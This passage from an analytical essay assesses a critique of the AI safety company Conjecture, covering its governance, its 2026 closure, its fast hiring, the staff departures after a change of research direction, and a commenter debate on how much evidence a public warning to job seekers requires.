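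These events support the commenter's doubts about OpenAI more than Omega's confidence. Such structures still have some use, because OpenAI's non-profit status gave public officials grounds to intervene when the company tried to remove the non-profit's control. Officials would have had no similar grounds at an ordinary start-up like Conjecture. Omega was right that Conjecture had fewer formal safeguards than either company, but it overestimated how well theirs would work against a popular chief executive. A springing board at Conjecture might have had the same difficulty if the staff had sided with Leahy.

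### What became of the business

After Verbalize, Conjecture kept looking for a commercial use for its ideas. Its roadmap for 2025 and beyond was about what it called cognitive software, continuing its aim of building AI systems that people could understand. Neither Verbalize nor this later work seems to have become a large business.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing down and that he was joining the campaign group Control AI as its US director. Conjecture had not released a leading language model in the three years since Omega's critique, so the outcome Omega feared did not happen. This is weak evidence of how the company would have handled success, because it apparently never had a product profitable enough to test its leaders' restraint. But it counts against Omega's prediction that failing products would push Conjecture into training larger models. The company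 may have lacked the money to try, but its chief executive did move to a group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

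## Growth, departures and advice to job seekers

Conjecture closed in 2026, more than three years after its fastest growth. Most of its staff in June 2023 had joined in 2022, and several of its best-known researchers had already left. Omega thought the company had hired too many people too early and advised job seekers to look elsewhere. Some current and former employees disagreed.

### From four people to at least 22

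According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Conjecture had four employees in late 2021 and at least 22 by June 2023. Omega took the later figure from LinkedIn, where people often leave an old job on their profile for months. But 23 people had answered the company's staff survey in April, so that count was probably about right.

Omega understood that growth had slowed in 2023 because Conjecture could not raise enough money for its plans. Lack of money had therefore already limited, to some extent, the junior hiring that Omega wanted the company to freeze. The advice mattered mainly for how Conjecture would spend its next large investment.

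The freeze had exceptions for senior research engineers and people who had managed large teams. Omega also suggested that Conjecture concentrate on one area, such as technical research, and keep its product and policy teams small or ask whether it needed them at all. The suggestion about products was hard to act on, because investors would not have welcomed losing the team that might earn their money back.

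Conjecture had some people who knew how to run a larger company. Gabriel Alfour had been chief executive of Marigold, a cryptocurrency software firm with more than 30 staff, and the chief of staff had helped to build teams at McKinsey and Meta. But none of these companies was a research laboratory, and Connor Leahy and Sid Black had learned mostly from EleutherAI, a volunteer group.

### Whether a research company should stay small

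Omega believed Conjecture was growing because it thought its results were good for such a young group and expected a larger staff to test more ideas and get more feedback. Omega replied that Redwood had done better with similar recruits, and that a company still looking for its main idea should stay small so it can change course.

A hits-based strategy gives the company a better answer than Omega allowed. Suppose again that a strong team has a 5 per cent chance of a hit on each short project and completes twelve in about six months. The table shows what happens if the company triples its staff, with and without a fall in quality.

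| Teams | Projects | Chance of a hit on each | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12 | 5% | 46% |
| Three | 36 | 5% | 84% |
| Three | 36 | 1.7% | 46% |
| Three | 36 | 1% | 30% |

Growth helps a lot if the new teams are as good as the old one. If fast hiring and thin supervision cut each project's chance of success to about a third, the company spends three times as much for the same result. Omega thought Conjecture's leaders were already overstretched, so it had reason to worry about such a drop, but it had no way to measure one.

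This argument for a larger team no longer applied once Conjecture chose a single agenda. A LessWrong user gave another, that Conjecture wanted to stay "slightly behind state of the art" and needed engineers to do so. The commenter with the twelve claims was more worried about security. Start-ups that grow too fast often lose their original culture, and in a company with dangerous secrets that could mean leaks. If each person has a 99 per cent chance of keeping a secret, there is a 96 per cent chance that four people will all keep it, but only an 80 per cent chance that 22 will. Conjecture's rule of telling few people about each project reduced this risk, but Leahy still had to choose those few from a group he knew less well. The commenter also thought it possible that many suitable, committed people wanted to join, and did not claim to know whether this was the case.

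Omega had exempted senior research engineers from the freeze, so the need for engineers is a weak objection to Omega's advice. The disagreement was about junior staff. An inexperienced engineer can be useful once someone has decided what to build, but Conjecture had only recently begun to work that out.

Omega said it could not think of any organisation that had expanded successfully before finding a product people wanted. OpenAI is a partial counterexample. It employed dozens of researchers on robotics, video games and language models before settling on the last, and had more than a hundred staff before it sold its first product in 2020. But it had far more money than Conjecture, so it could afford to abandon whole projects.

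Marius objected to the recommendation itself, arguing that outsiders usually lack the context to say when a company should hire. That is a fair point about any particular appointment, but Omega's general concern about fast growth was easier for outsiders to accept. JWS, who had criticised much of the post, agreed that growing so fast would probably cause organisational problems.

### Who left, and when

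The two researchers who wrote as janus left Conjecture in late 2022, around the time it decided to focus on a single agenda. They continued to publish as janus.

Conjecture lost more people in the first half of 2023. The EA Forum commenter who had planned a separate critique, probably Ryan Carey, wrote that, as they understood it, Leahy had told the interpretability team to work on cognitive emulation instead, and most of the team had left. The commenter added that "this wasn't a smooth breakup" and that turnover had been especially high in the previous couple of months. Omega also said that many interpretability researchers left after the change of direction, but did not say how the company had handled it.

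Lee Sharkey, who had led the work on sparse coding, was among those who left Conjecture. He co-founded Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Apollo announced its launch at the end of May 2023. Beren Millidge had also left Conjecture by June and later co-founded Zyphra, a company that trains its own AI models.

None of the people named as having left explained their reasons in the comments on Omega's post, so the account of the break-up is second-hand. The change of direction could explain most of the departures even if Leahy treated everyone well. A researcher who has spent years learning to study the inside of neural networks may prefer to change employers and keep doing that work. It would be more worrying if people had left because they thought the new plan was dangerous or their managers dishonest, but the commenter did not report either.

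These departures are probably the best evidence for Omega's argument about growth, although Omega did not use them that way. Omega had warned that a large team would make it harder to change direction. Conjecture did change direction, but it seems to have lost most of a team in doing so. If it had chosen an agenda before hiring, it could have recruited people who wanted to work on that agenda. But it would then have had no interpretability team to produce the work on sparse coding, which became its most successful research topic.

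The commenter also wrote that much talent had been lost. This was true for Conjecture, but less so for AI safety as a whole, because Sharkey and some others continued similar work elsewhere.

### The cancelled workshop

The same commenter said Conjecture had abruptly cancelled an interpretability workshop after some participants had flown to the United Kingdom for it. The comment gave no date or reason. If most of the interpretability team had just resigned, the company may have had nobody left to run it.

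Two people who had worked at Conjecture replied to this comment, and neither disputed the story. One of them said they would discuss only what it was like to work there, so the lack of a denial is weak evidence that the story is true. The allegation is still easier to check than most criticisms of Conjecture, since every invited participant would know whether it was true. If it was, the company treated its guests badly, and either decided hastily to change direction or failed to consider the consequences.

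### What people said about working there

The commenter who described the workshop said they had heard at least six stories, none of them positive, and that these were about as negative as any set of testimonials they had heard about an effective altruist organisation.

A current employee, whom another commenter called Jonathan, replied that he enjoyed working at Conjecture and had grown a lot there, personally and professionally. He said he had asked six colleagues, who all said the same. A former employee who had recently left broadly agreed and called the staff an impressive group. The former employee said the work was occasionally quite intense, but thought this was normal for such a young company and recommended working there, especially to people in Europe who wanted to work on alignment.

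These accounts could all be accurate. Stories that reach a critic privately are likely to be complaints, because people content with their jobs have little reason to seek advice or sympathy. The half dozen also included people who had only considered working at Conjecture. People who turned down a job there may remember the company's faults as a reason, and rejected applicants may resent the company. The comment did not distinguish these people from employees or indicate how many of the stories concerned the same few events.

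Jonathan's sample had the opposite problem because it left out everyone who had resigned, and the unhappiest employees are usually the first to leave. After most of the interpretability team left, the remaining staff would have been happier on average than the staff a few months earlier. Jonathan did not say how he chose the six. He may have asked friends, and colleagues may not have wanted to complain to him while outsiders were attacking their employer.

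Even if Jonathan had chosen the six at random, he could easily have missed a few dissatisfied people. If he had 21 colleagues and five were unhappy, there would still be a 15 per cent chance that all six were happy. With three unhappy colleagues, the chance would be 34 per cent. His result does make widespread misery unlikely among those who stayed.

The recently departed employee's opinion is harder to dismiss as loyalty, but it came from one person who volunteered it. Other former staff may have kept quiet because the field was small and they needed references or wanted to stay on good terms with friends.

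Unsigned staff comments from January 2023 on Welcome to the Jungle, a recruitment website, also praise the company. One person in operations wrote that people enjoyed working together and that the company took their wellbeing very seriously. Another found the problems difficult but liked the speed of the work. The comments came after janus had left but before Conjecture published the cognitive emulation proposal, so they don't show how staff felt afterward. Staff also had a reason to write favorably, because the site is meant to attract applicants.

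A software engineer commented that very few companies in the world had Conjecture's technical skill in training language models, and that everyone owned their own projects. This suggests that a capable engineer could learn a great deal there, and it fits Omega's warning that Conjecture suited people who could work with little mentorship. Companies in the AI race also value skill in training language models, so an employee who learned it at Conjecture might later use it for capabilities research.

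Marius asked why Omega had not spoken to the company's effective altruist employees about what they had learned, since outsiders could not see the secret research or most of the engineering. He asked several current and former employees himself, and they expected Conjecture to prepare people better for a career in alignment than, for example, a Google team that did not work on alignment. Omega disagreed because the best technology companies and university groups had far more senior people to learn from.

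Conjecture's employees knew what they had learned there, but many may not have known how it compared with what they would have learned at Google. Omega could compare the number of experienced researchers at each place, but that is only an indirect measure of teaching, because a junior engineer at a large company may rarely speak to its leading scientists. So people could sincerely say they had grown a lot at Conjecture, and Omega could still be right that they would have learned more elsewhere.

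If Marius was Marius Hobbhahn, he was the chief executive of Apollo Research, which he had founded with Sharkey. He may therefore have relied partly on new colleagues who would have known Conjecture well. He also had some reason to welcome criticism of Conjecture, since it competed with Apollo to hire alignment researchers in London. His defence of the company is therefore a little more persuasive.

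Neither Conjecture nor its critics published how many of the company's staff from the start of 2023 were still there a year later, and which teams the others had left. Those figures would have been more informative than any of these opinions, because readers could have seen whether the problem was limited to interpretability.

### Whether a warning needs more proof than a recommendation

Marius thought Omega's evidence was too incomplete to justify telling the public to avoid Conjecture. He wrote that such advice required "an extremely high bar of evidence" because an inexperienced job seeker might read the post and decide not to apply. He thought Omega had used its influence irresponsibly.

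Another commenter asked why Omega should not say that better jobs existed if it believed this was more likely than not. The commenter said that Omega had given its reasons and readers could judge them. The commenter also thought it hard to dispute Omega's original claim that Conjecture might "plausibly" do more harm than good.

Marius replied that the same was true of almost every alignment organisation. For example, Redwood's interpretability research might accidentally help developers build more powerful systems, and a public letter organised by the Center for AI Safety might have turned people against safety work. He rightly called the standard "basically meaningless without expected values". An applicant choosing between employers needs to know how likely and how large the harms and benefits are, which the word "plausibly" doesn't convey.

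Rohin, probably Rohin Shah, disagreed with Marius about the burden of proof. Rohin had advised individuals against particular employers on less evidence than Omega had collected. Marius had too, but only after considering each person's circumstances. He thought a public warning needed much more proof because it reached many people who lacked context. Rohin asked whether Marius would also demand a great deal of evidence before anyone could publicly recommend an employer. He said nobody would accuse someone of irresponsibility for writing only that Conjecture was a great place doing great work.

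Rohin saw reason to be more lenient towards recommendations because they help new organisations get started and make people enthusiastic about the community's work. But he gave more weight to incentives. An organisation will always recommend itself, while a person who warns against it gains nothing and may suffer for it. The organisation will also correct mistakes in a negative account but has no reason to correct them in a flattering one. If readers then demand more proof from critics, they will hear mostly praise, much of it unchecked.

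He concluded that warnings should need less evidence than recommendations, for which people in practice demanded almost none. He would have preferred them to demand more for recommendations, but if he could change only the standard for warnings, he would lower it to almost nothing. In any case, he thought warnings should need much less evidence than Omega had provided.

Marius accepted that a warning should not need more proof than a recommendation, and became more convinced that Omega's advice was appropriate. He now called the advice badly worded rather than unjustified. He still thought that both warnings and recommendations should mention when they do not apply, and that a warning sounds more severe at the end of a long investigation than in a passing comment. On LessWrong he called the concession an important update to his view of the post.

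The discussion under Omega's post partly supports Rohin's view. The person who had recently left Conjecture recommended it in two short paragraphs, and nobody called that an irresponsible use of influence. But Rohin's argument from incentives relies on the organisation being able to correct a critic's mistakes, which Conjecture could have done on hiring or mentorship but not on the confidential allegations. Anonymity also protected Omega from much of the punishment that Rohin thought discouraged critics, so readers had less need to compensate by asking for less proof.

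Rohin's argument is about what people should feel free to say. Even if a warning can be published with little proof, job seekers don't have to follow it and still need to decide how much of it to believe.

### Someone with no other offer

Bruce, who did not work in AI safety, asked whether Omega wanted everyone to reject an offer from Conjecture, whatever their seniority, or only people with other options. He also asked whether someone should still reject it if the alternative was independent research on a grant. He doubted that Omega's preferred employers could take many more people, especially as interest in AI was rising, and he had heard from people in the field that it was short of mentors.

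Omega answered that people able to get an offer from Conjecture could usually find something better than independent research, because organisations in the field competed for the same few candidates. If the alignment groups were full, these people could become research assistants, start a doctorate or join an applied machine-learning team at a large technology company. Omega expected these options to have room for many people, though it admitted that most were competitive. It thought independent research suited few people and did not generally recommend it. In the revised critique, it was "somewhat ambivalent" between independent research and working at Conjecture.

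This reply is less reassuring for beginners than for experienced engineers. Omega itself had said that Conjecture, like Redwood, mostly hired people without experience in machine-learning research. Many of them would have struggled to get a research job at a leading university or a technology company, where they would have competed with applicants who had that experience. To start a doctorate, they would also have had to wait for the next round of admissions, while Conjecture was offering a salary immediately.

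Location also limited the alternatives for Europeans without the right to work in the United States. Of the ten organisations and academics that Omega named as better options, only DeepMind and David Krueger, then at Cambridge, were mainly based in Britain. One EA Forum reader valued Conjecture for making London a centre of AI safety work, which Europeans could reach much more easily than the San Francisco Bay Area.

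For someone in that position, Omega's ambivalence was more useful than its original advice to stay away. They could ask Conjecture who would supervise them, whether they would have to work on products, and how many people had left the team they would join. If the answers were good, they would probably learn more in a job with colleagues than working alone on a grant, and they could keep applying elsewhere.
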